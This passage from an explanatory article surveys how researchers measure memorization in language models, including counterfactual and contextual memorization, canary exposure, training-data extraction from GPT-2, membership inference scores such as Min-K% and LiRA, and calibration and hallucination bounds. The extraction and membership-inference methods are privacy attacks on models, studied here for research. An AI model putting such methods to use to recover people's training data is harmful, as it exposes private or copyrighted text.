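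Liu and colleagues then showed that an exact-match definition of "left out" can be misleading. They took recent texts that the models could not have memorized, such as a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at positions that varied between copies. After further training on these copies of the post, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word. Models mostly could not do this after training on texts cut into chunks of 25 tokens, but they generally could after training on copies with letters randomly switched between upper and lower case.

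Unlearning is the removal of chosen content, called the forget set, from a model. The usual standard for it is a model retrained without the forget set. These experiments show that a retrained model may still be able to produce text from the forget set. If it can, either the remaining training data contains the content in another form or the text is predictable without it.

### A stricter baseline for competence

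The model trained without a text also needs to be a fair measure of competence. If it overfits its other training data, its predictions on the missing text get worse, and the counterfactual score rises even if the model trained on the text has not improved. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure called contextual memorization. It compares the model trained on the text with the best result that the model trained without it ever achieves:

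contextual memorization = (L_best − L_with) / L_best

L_with is the current log-loss on the text for a model trained with it. L_best is the lowest log-loss on the text that a model trained without it reaches at any epoch. The score is zero until L_with falls below L_best. The counterfactual version in the same paper replaces L_best with the log-loss that the model trained without the text has at the same epoch.

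With invented figures, the two scores might develop like this:

| Epoch | Log-loss with the text | Log-loss without it | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

At epoch 3, the model trained on the text is already ahead, but the model trained without it will later reach a log-loss below 2.4 by learning the language. By epoch 20, the second model has overfitted, and the contextual score doesn't count the resulting rise in its log-loss. Since that model's best log-loss is never higher than its log-loss at a given epoch, the contextual score can't exceed the counterfactual one, and contextual memorization can't begin earlier than counterfactual memorization. The difference matters for results like those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models trained for about 55 epochs after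 they began to overfit.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the idea with an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Even if both recite it equally well, the German speaker has less to memorize because they can predict much of it from knowing the language.

Tests of the measures used formal languages, artificial languages whose grammar the researchers write themselves, so that they could control how often each string occurred and rule out stray copies. In one experiment, they trained Mistral 7B on data containing three strings that differed in frequency. A conventional measure counts a string as memorized once its log-loss falls below a fixed threshold of 0.2. By that measure, the model memorized the most frequent string at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures both reversed this order, with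 the rarest string memorized first.

The reversal occurred because a frequent string shares more grammatical rules with other strings. A model trained without it can still learn most of its structure, so the model trained on it has to do better before the improvement counts as memorization. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the same order here, but contextual memorization began no earlier than counterfactual memorization and had lower scores. The order varied across the languages tested.

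A fixed confidence threshold also didn't work consistently across languages. At the epoch when the model predicted unseen strings best, a threshold of 0.2 classified none of the training strings as memorized in a high-entropy language and nearly all of them in a low-entropy one. By the contextual measure, the model had memorized nearly all the strings in the high-entropy language and a sizable share in the low-entropy one. So competence and memorization grew together, and a model at its most competent had already memorized some of its training data.

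### Does a second model's success rule out memorization?

Ghosh and colleagues also re-examined passages that earlier research had reported as memorized by Pythia 1B. They could not retrain Pythia without each passage, so they used OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset, to estimate what a competent model would predict. In a random sample of 10,000 passages, OLMo-1B predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly in 52.39% of the passages and matched or beat Pythia on 38.52%.

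The paper concludes that most reported cases are predictable and would not count as contextual memorization. Some of its examples clearly support this, including numbered variables, consecutive dates and repeated "lorem ipsum". But only 38.52% of the cases, not most, meet the paper's own criterion that the second model do at least as well as the first.

The examples also include the Mozilla software licence, a passage from the Book of Acts and an integrity hash, which is a long string of random-looking characters that browsers use to check a downloaded file. OLMo-1B completed the hash perfectly. General competence wouldn't let a model guess those characters, so by far the most likely explanation is that both training sets contained the same code. The same is probably true of the Bible passage. A second model's success shows that completing the text doesn't depend on the first model's dataset,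 but both models may have memorized it.

This filter may be acceptable for privacy, since text that appears in two large datasets is unlikely to be one person's secret. For copyright, however, it could remove the famous works that models memorize best. Substitutes for retraining that use less compute all have to deal with this overlap between datasets.

### How many copies does it take?

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reduced the overlap by controlling the number of copies. For each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), they trained a standard model and a second model on the same data plus inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, then randomly chose how often to insert each text, from 0 to 256 times.

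The researchers used these models to test membership inference, or deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The table shows how well log-loss alone distinguished inserted texts from omitted ones for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a random inserted text ranks above a random omitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

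| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Confidence is almost useless for telling which texts a model trained on when the training data contained one copy of each, but nearly perfect when it contained 64. Low counts are difficult partly because some texts are easier to predict than others, and this variation hides small effects of training.

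Confidence also rises before a model can reproduce a text. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies made a statistically significant difference to log-loss, but a test of verbatim reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies.

Memorization depends on the size of the dataset and when the copies appear in training, as well as on the number of copies. The same number had less effect in the larger dataset. When 1-billion-parameter models were trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, they no longer showed memorization at the end. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the models memorized more than when the texts were spread throughout. A low counterfactual score can therefore mean that the model forgot the text or that other copies took its place.

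A high score is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the facts in a text without storing its wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply personal details in response to new prompts. When the prompt contained only a person's name and the biography had appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. Training on the biographies clearly changed the paraphrase-trained model's predictions, but much of the change was factual recall.

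### The effect of a single exposure

Comparing many models on the same text controls for how hard that text is to predict. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web texts. For each text, they could compare a target model's log-loss with the typical values from models trained with and without that text.

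Even with 128 comparison models, the test was weak after one epoch. Its best AUROC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and it scored 0.553 on the model with about 1 billion. The test worked better when training data was repeated. On a 44-million-parameter model, it scored 0.620 after one pass through the dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, although the total number of training tokens was the same.

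The scores from Zhang and colleagues come from 60 epochs of training, but large language models often train on most of their data only once. Given these figures, a model's confidence on an ordinary document will usually be similar whether or not the document was in its training data. AUROC describes the whole collection, so some individual texts may still show large effects.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easy a text was to extract and how easy it was to identify as training data. Duplicates may explain this, since they make a passage easier to extract but also help models trained without a particular copy to predict it.

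The computation needed for retraining limits these comparisons. The *Hubble* models and results took 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and their largest dataset was a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. *TRAP* shows that a single pair of models can give an unbiased estimate of a text's counterfactual effect if one of the models trains on a random half of the data. But the estimate for any one text is noisy because it depends on the random split and on chance variation in training.

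## Can confidence be corrected for predictability without retraining?

Researchers can correct confidence for predictability without retraining a model, but only roughly. The methods all compare the model's probability for a text with an estimate of how likely the text was anyway. This works well for random secrets that researchers plant in the training data, because they know exactly how predictable those secrets are. For ordinary text, they have to estimate predictability with a compression program, a smaller model or the same model with unrelated prompts, and each of these misses some kinds of predictability. On clean tests, the best-known corrections do no better than chance at telling whether a large model trained on an ordinary document.

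### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A phrase's log-loss is therefore weak evidence of whether the model memorized it, unless it is compared with the log-loss of similar phrases.

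To make that comparison fair, they planted the text themselves. They inserted a sentence with a random part, which they call a canary, into the training data. After training, they ranked it by log-loss among all the sentences they could have planted instead. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank)

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on 5 megabytes of financial news with the canary "The random number is 281265017" planted in it. Nine digits allow a billion possible canaries. The model ranked the planted one first, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or 29.9 bits, the maximum. A rank of 1,000 would have given 19.9 bits, and a rank in the middle of the list 1 bit. Jagielski (2023) notes in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a canary should have an exposure of about 1 when the model has memorized nothing.

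The canary's log-loss was 14.63 bits, which implies a mean confidence of at least 0.32 per digit. That would be unremarkable in ordinary prose, but a model that had not memorized the number could average only 0.1. The next most likely number, 281265117, differed in one digit and was about 15 times less likely.

Exposure also gives a false-alarm rate. An exposure of 10 means that only about one in 1,000 possible canaries has a probability as high as the planted one. Because the researchers chose the canary at random, a model that had not been trained on it would rank it that high only about one time in 1,000.

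High exposure doesn't mean the model will output the secret. In the same experiment, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for their extraction method to recover it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, still uses exposure to detect changes in a planted code's probability that are too small to show up in generated text, and measures recovery of the code separately.

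Exposure is hard to apply to text that nobody planted in the training data. A researcher could rank "eleven green umbrellas" among phrases with other numbers and colours. But people write about two black umbrellas more often than eleven green ones, so the alternatives would differ in predictability even before the model was trained on the page.

### Compression programs and smaller models

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) looked for memorized natural text in 600,000 samples generated by the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Ranking the samples by log-loss produced many false alarms. For example, GPT-2 gave a high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to endless repetitions of "I love you".

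They therefore looked for samples that GPT-2 predicted much better than a second predictor did. For one comparison, the second predictor was zlib, a compression program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. The zlib score divides GPT-2's average log-loss by the number of bits in the compressed text. Other comparisons used smaller versions of GPT-2, which have less capacity to memorize rare text. Suppose the large model has a log-loss of 0.5 bits per token on two samples. If a small model has a log-loss of 0.55 bits on the first, the ratio of the large model's loss to the small model's is 0.91, and the text is probably just easy. If the small model has a log-loss of 5 bits on the second, the ratio is 0.1, and the large model has some knowledge that the small one lacks.

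For each score, the researchers inspected 100 of the 1,000 highest-ranked samples and searched for them on the web and in GPT-2's training data. The table shows how many of each 100 they classed as memorized, for three ways of generating the samples:

| Ranking | No prompt | No prompt, high starting temperature | Short web prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
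| Ratio to GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) | 38 | 33 | 45 |

The smaller reference model did better than the medium one in every column, as expected if the medium model had memorized more of the text, which would hide the large model's memorization.

The references also turned up different material. The zlib ratio mostly found common text such as news headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string, while the ratio to GPT-2 Small found 13. The difference reflects what each reference can predict. A compression program can discount a repeated sentence, but it has no model of English, so it treats "safe and sound" as no more predictable than "eleven green". A small language model can predict the stock phrase, but it has learned fewer facts than a large one. If only the large model has learned who wrote a book,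 the ratio between the two models makes factual recall look like memorization of a passage.

The hits also include some predictable text. Of the 604 memorized samples the researchers found in total, 54 were licences or similar notices and 10 were lists of numbers such as dates and sequences. The researchers counted a match in the training data as memorized even if the model could have worked out the text.

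The compression ratio is less useful when the candidates are alike. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) used it to choose among several generated suffixes for one prefix and found only a marginal improvement. Alternative endings to the same passage probably compress about equally well.

### The least confident tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, detect training text without a second predictor. They assume that unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives very low probability, and that training text contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is the average log-probability of the least probable k% of tokens, with k set to 20.

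The Velmora sentence shows why this might work. It has 24 tokens, so a k of 12.5 selects the three with the lowest confidence. For the model trained on the page, all three have a confidence of 0.96, and their average log-loss is 0.06 bits. For the model without the page, the average is at least 6 bits, because "reached", "eleven" and "green" are among its poor predictions. Leaving out the easy tokens keeps them from diluting the difference.

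But a text can also lack surprising words because it is simple. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to classify unseen text that consists of common words as training data.

Min-K%++ tries to correct for this by taking into account how open each position was. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a successor, gives the score for each token as

(log p − μ) / σ

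Here p is the model's confidence in the token, and μ is the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability, which equals the negative of the entropy. The standard deviation of the log-probabilities under the same weighting is σ. Min-K%++ then averages the scores of the lowest-scoring tokens, as Min-K% does.

Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.01. If it gave the other 0.99 to a single word, the score is about −10. If it instead gave 25 words a probability of 0.02 each and 50 words, including this one, 0.01 each, the score is −1. The same probability is a strong sign of unfamiliar text in the first case but a weak one in the second, where no word was likely.

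The weakness of this correction is that the baseline comes from the same model. Memorizing "eleven" raises the model's confidence in that word and lowers the entropy at that position. At a probability of 0.97, with the rest spread evenly, "eleven" scores 0.18, while the predictable "sound" at 0.99 scores 0.10. The formula uses the model's current uncertainty because it can't recover how uncertain the model would have been if it hadn't trained on the page.

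### How well does membership inference work?

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia articles about events. It contains 394 articles from before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 from 2023 or later, which they could not have seen. Min-K% averaged an AUROC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for log-loss.

However, old and new articles differ in more than membership. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Debeshee Das and colleagues that used no language model, only a classifier based on which words occurred in each article. The classifier caught 94.7% of the older articles in WikiMIA at a false-alarm rate of 5%, much better than the best published method on that benchmark. A detector can thus score well on WikiMIA by recognizing old articles.

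Another benchmark, MIMIR, draws both seen and unseen texts from The Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and removes unseen texts that overlap with the training data. Because this filter applies only to the unseen texts, it introduces another difference between the two groups. On some versions of MIMIR, another word-based classifier distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues used the order of the training data to make a cleaner comparison. Developers shuffle the data before training, so texts from just before and just after a given point are alike on average. The researchers took a version of Pythia saved partway through training and used texts from before that point as members and later texts as non-members. They checked that word-based classifiers could not separate the two groups, and did the same with OLMo 7B.

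The table compares AUROC for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on all three kinds of test, with OLMo in the last column. The MIMIR figures come from the project page for Min-K%++ by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024).

| Score | WikiMIA | MIMIR | Clean split, Pythia 2.8B | Clean split, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.61 | 0.535 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Ratio to zlib | 0.65 | 0.536 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
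| Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.542 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | – | 0.553 | 0.489 | 0.490 |

None of the clean results in the table differs significantly from 0.5. The earlier success of these scores seems to come more from the benchmarks than from memorization. Even on less strict tests, the refinements don't always help. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K%++ averaged 0.594 on 32-token texts across five older models with up to 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.622 for plain log-loss.

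The clean tests concern typical documents, most of which a model encounters about once. They don't rule out detecting particular kinds of text, such as computer code, or text with many copies. In the *Hubble* experiments, log-loss alone almost perfectly identified passages that had 64 copies in the training data. The clean tests are also consistent with the high hit rates for GPT-2, which came from the extreme end of a ranking of 200,000 samples. A score can find a few heavily memorized passages there even if it fails on the average document.

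Attacks that involve retraining indicate how much signal there is to find. The test that compared log-losses across more than 4,000 models, called the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), fits one curve to the log-losses of models trained with a text and another to those of models trained without it, then checks which curve better explains the tested model's log-loss. Its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions, and more comparison models would probably not have helped much. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a revised version of the study, found that the last doubling of the number of comparison models improved the score for a 140-million-parameter model by only 0.2%.

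The verdicts on individual texts are also less stable than the average. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set their order. The overall AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but at a 2% false-alarm rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. This may be partly because texts seen late in training are easier to detect, and a new order changes which texts those are.

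Correctly identifying a text as training data may have little to do with verbatim memorization. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were training texts. Yet the highest extraction probability for a 50-token suffix in the group was 0.0067, and most were around 10^−44 or lower.

These limits remain in research from 2026. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier tests overstated LiRA's effectiveness, and that its scores are better for ranking texts by risk than for deciding whether each one was in the training data. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that newer variants need fewer comparison models but still identifies retraining as the main obstacle to routine use.

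Correcting for predictability is easier with fine-tuning data, because the model from before fine-tuning often still exists and can serve as the comparison model that wasn't trained on the text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the two models and finds the strongest signal at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. When the fine-tuned model's top prediction is right, both models typically give the token a high probability, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of membership. But fine-tuning can also raise the correct token's probability from, say, 0.001 to 0.2 without making it the top prediction, and that increase is informative about membership.

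### Prior-aware memorization

For a large base model, no earlier version without the text exists. Tiwari and colleagues, whose "John Doe" example illustrates stock phrases, propose to use the model itself as the baseline but with a different prefix. Their measure, prior-aware memorization, starts from Bayes' rule for a prefix p and a suffix s:

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p)

The probability of a suffix given its prefix, P(s | p), can be high because the suffix is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because it is closely tied to this prefix, which makes P(p | s) / P(p) large. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals P(s | p) / P(s), the factor by which the prefix raises the probability of the suffix.

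A sequence counts as memorized if it clears two thresholds:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first threshold, m, requires a real chance that the model will generate the suffix. Tiwari and colleagues set it to 0.01 for four-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. The second, n, is meant to remove common text. They set it to the average ratio for text that any model should find easy, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They use seven short sentences for the four-token test and five longer passages for the 50-token test, and recalculate n for each model.

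To estimate P(s), they give the model 5,000 random prefixes from the training data, measure the probability of the suffix after each one and average the results. They repeat this five times.

Two invented cases show the calculation. Suppose a model gives "United States of America" a probability of 0.05 after "I live in the" and an average probability of 0.00001 after random prefixes. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.00001, or 5,000. The suffix "eleven green umbrellas" in the Velmora sentence also has four tokens, and the token confidences multiply to 0.92. If the suffix's average probability after random prefixes is 0.000000001, the ratio is 920 million. Both suffixes clear the first threshold. If n is set at one million using the easy sentences, only the umbrella suffix counts as memorized.

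Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization, the effect of leaving the text out of training. They trained 124-million-parameter models on Wikipedia text and chose 50 prefix–suffix pairs in which the suffix was a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurred once. For each pair, they trained another model on data without that exact combination, keeping the name wherever it followed other prefixes. The logarithm of the ratio correlated with the counterfactual score at 0.71.

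That figure is weaker support than it looks because both scores start from the same number, the log-probability that the original model gives to the suffix after its prefix. Each score subtracts a different baseline from it. Even if these three quantities were unrelated and varied equally, the scores would have a correlation of 0.5. A second experiment provides better evidence because the researchers controlled the cause. They varied the mix of exact copies and loose near-duplicates of invented sentences, and both scores rose as exact copies replaced near-duplicates.

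They then applied the test to Llama and OPT, two families of open models from Meta. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. They also tested 1,000 sequences from the SATML challenge, a 2023 competition in extracting training data. The organizers had chosen sequences that occur only once in The Pile, and about 40% of the extractable ones failed. The failure rate generally rose with model size.

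Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the failing sequences are common text that a model could produce without training on them specifically. The test can't establish that, because P(s) comes from a model that did train on them. A heavily repeated passage may become more likely after many kinds of prefixes, which lowers its ratio even though the model has memorized it word for word. The researchers themselves suggest this is why the ratio levels off for the most strongly memorized pairs.

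### Counting sequences and other false alarms

A high ratio can also occur without memorization. For example, any model that can count might give a probability of 0.9 to "0xf3, 26: 0xf4" as the continuation of the list "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25:". After a random prefix, such as part of a recipe or a football report, the same string might have a probability of 10^−14. The ratio is 9 × 10^13, so the list easily passes both thresholds even if it never occurred in training.

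Copying causes the same error. If the prefix contains an unusual name and the suffix repeats it, the suffix is likely after this prefix and very unlikely after others. Factual recall also causes this error, since "The Origin of Species" makes "Charles Darwin" far more likely than a random prefix does. The ratio measures how much the prefix raises the suffix's probability, and memorization of the passage is only one possible reason for a large increase.

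The threshold n should account for some of this, because "Thank you for your time" also makes "and consideration" much more likely than usual. But the sentences used to set n are all polite messages, advertising and introductions to guides, with no lists, code or facts. A researcher could check a numbered list by changing its starting point, since a model that is only counting should continue the new list equally well.

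Estimating P(s) is also hard when the suffix is rare. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate is at most 1/(4c) for c random prefixes. With 5,000 prefixes, the standard error is therefore at most about 0.007, but that bound is too loose to be useful when the true value is a billionth. If one of those prefixes happens to give the suffix a probability of 0.5, the average is at least 0.0001, and the ratio can be no higher than 10,000.

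Some of the published scores are also puzzling. For example, "Saginaw Bay" has a ratio of 2.9 after the words "and is a tributary to". If the name cleared the first threshold, its probability after random prefixes must have averaged at least 0.3%, which is implausibly high for a bay in Michigan. Either the scores are on some other scale, or the random prefixes were more closely related to the suffixes than they were meant to be. Until it is clear which, the 55% to 90% range is best treated as provisional.

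### Why books give cleaner results

The failure rates appear to conflict with the negative controls on books, where ordinary unseen prose never came close to the extraction threshold. Much of the difference comes from suffix length. The 90% figure is for four-token names, for which a threshold of 0.01 requires a mean confidence of only 32% per token, while the book study required 87% over 50 tokens. A model can often reach 32% by predicting which politician or country fits the context.

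For 50-token suffixes, the first threshold in the prior-aware test is a probability of 0.0001, or about 83% per token. Judging by the book controls, prose that passes it is almost certainly memorized, but few long sequences pass. When Tiwari and colleagues varied n for the OPT models, the number of 50-token sequences that passed both thresholds stayed between 4 and 29. At their lowest setting, n is zero and the second threshold has almost no effect, so at most about 29 of the 5,000 sampled sequences can have passed the first for any of those models. A percentage based on so few cases could change a lot with another sample.

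The kind of text also matters. The 5,000 sequences are a random sample of web data, which includes product pages, code and lists of links, whereas a model can complete little of a novel by following a pattern. Each SATML sequence occurs once in exact form, but it may still have near-duplicates or follow a predictable format.

The two tests also use different baselines. The book controls estimate what competence alone can achieve, while the prior-aware test measures how likely a suffix is without its usual prefix. A software licence that the model has memorized word for word could score far above the level for unseen text, yet fail the prior-aware test because the model tends to produce it in many contexts.

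## What does good calibration say about the source of confidence?

Good calibration provides almost no evidence about where a model's confidence comes from. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, and this can be true whether it is recalling stored facts, making educated guesses or applying grammar. The main exception is facts that follow no pattern. A model can't guess these correctly often enough to justify high confidence, so calibrated high confidence on them suggests memorization. Post-training usually makes calibration worse, so the same probability can correspond to different accuracy in a chat model and its base model.

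### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

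ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here is an invented set of 200 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.065. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. This model is overconfident in every bin.

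### Different sources, same calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about regional capitals that it learned imperfectly. It gives each answer a probability of 0.8 and gets 80 right. It then answers 100 questions about the nationality of obscure ice hockey players in a league where 80% of players are Canadian. It has learned nothing about these players, so it answers "Canadian" every time with a probability of 0.8, and again gets 80 right. Both sets have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, as does any mixture of them, and both appear as the same single point on a plot of accuracy against confidence.

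A mixture can even look calibrated when neither part is. If the model had got 90 capitals and 70 nationalities right, it would have been underconfident on the capitals and overconfident on the nationalities, but its combined accuracy would still have matched its 80% confidence.

Calibration also differs from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. In published tests on factual questions, the paper finds that the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona, Geva and Matias also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong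 25% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

Better discrimination wouldn't necessarily reveal the source of confidence either. The model was right about 80 of the hockey players without having learned any player's nationality.

Developers can also change calibration without changing what a model has stored. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to two options, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 0.81 and 0.19. If the model is right 81% of the time on such questions, it is now calibrated.

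### Why log-loss favours calibration

Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of its answers to some yes-or-no questions, but only 60% of them are right. Its average log-loss is 1.004 bits. Lowering its confidence to 0.6 on all of these questions would reduce the loss to 0.971 bits without the model learning anything new about any of them.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training on log-loss should leave few such easy improvements unused. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on the test data. They assume that ordinary training finds these adjustments, which is plausible, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

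Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument with calculus. Take all the responses that a model rates above some threshold, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the log-loss is

slope = (model's total probability for these responses) − (their share of real text)

If the model assigns the group a total probability of 0.5 but the group makes up only 0.4 of real text, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s would reduce the loss. The slope is zero only when the two figures match.

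Neither argument depends on how the model reached its predictions. Log-loss penalizes a mismatch between confidence and frequency in the same way whether the model is recalling a half-learned capital city or guessing from the make-up of a hockey league.

### Tokens and answers

A model can be calibrated for the next token without being reliable about facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish.

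One answer can also have many wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives a probability of 0.50 to "Paris", 0.25 to "It's Paris" and 0.15 to "The capital of France is Paris". Its confidence in the answer is the sum, 0.90, although no single wording has a probability above 0.50.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, sometimes using another language model. The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. The model is semantically calibrated if that share matches how often the group's answer is right.

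They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a full sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a small model that has learned few of the facts can be as well calibrated as a large one that has learned many. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good calibration indicates stored knowledge.

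Calibration broke down on mathematics when base models wrote out their reasoning first. On the easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but answers varied so much across the 50 samples that semantic confidence was too low. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this, because in their theory calibration requires a model to be able to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. They also trained a small add-on to make that prediction from the question alone. It tended to work best on the Qwen2.5 models that were best calibrated.

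Semantic confidence is a poor tool for finding verbatim memorization because it adds together the probabilities of different wordings with the same meaning. A model concentrates probability on one wording when it has memorized a passage, but can spread it over several when it has learned a fact, and adding the probabilities removes that difference.

### Must a calibrated model invent facts?

Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods about certain kinds of arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. Their argument doesn't apply to systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from a rule.

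Imagine ten training documents that each state someone's birthday. Four give Anna's, three give Ben's, and one each gives Carla's, Dev's and Ewa's. Three of the ten documents contain a fact that occurs only once, so the monofact rate is 0.3. The classical Good–Turing method uses this rate to estimate the missing mass, the chance that the next document from the same source will state a fact absent from the sample. Ten documents are too few for a reliable estimate, but it improves with more data.

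A calibrated model has to reflect that chance, so it gives roughly 30% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. It cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that 30% goes to false statements. These errors concern only the unseen birthdays, and the model may still reproduce those of Carla, Dev and Ewa perfectly, since they serve only to estimate how much is missing.

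The full bound is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

In this bound, n is the number of training documents, e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose the monofact rate is 0.20, miscalibration is 0.05, there are a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, and δ is 0.01. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.006, so at least 14% of the model's statements are false. The miscalibration term compares whole distributions over statements, so we can't substitute an ECE from a multiple-choice test.

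The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- Each training document states at most one fact, and all the stated facts are true.
- Falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and have equal expected probability in the source of the training data.
- The model writes without a prompt.

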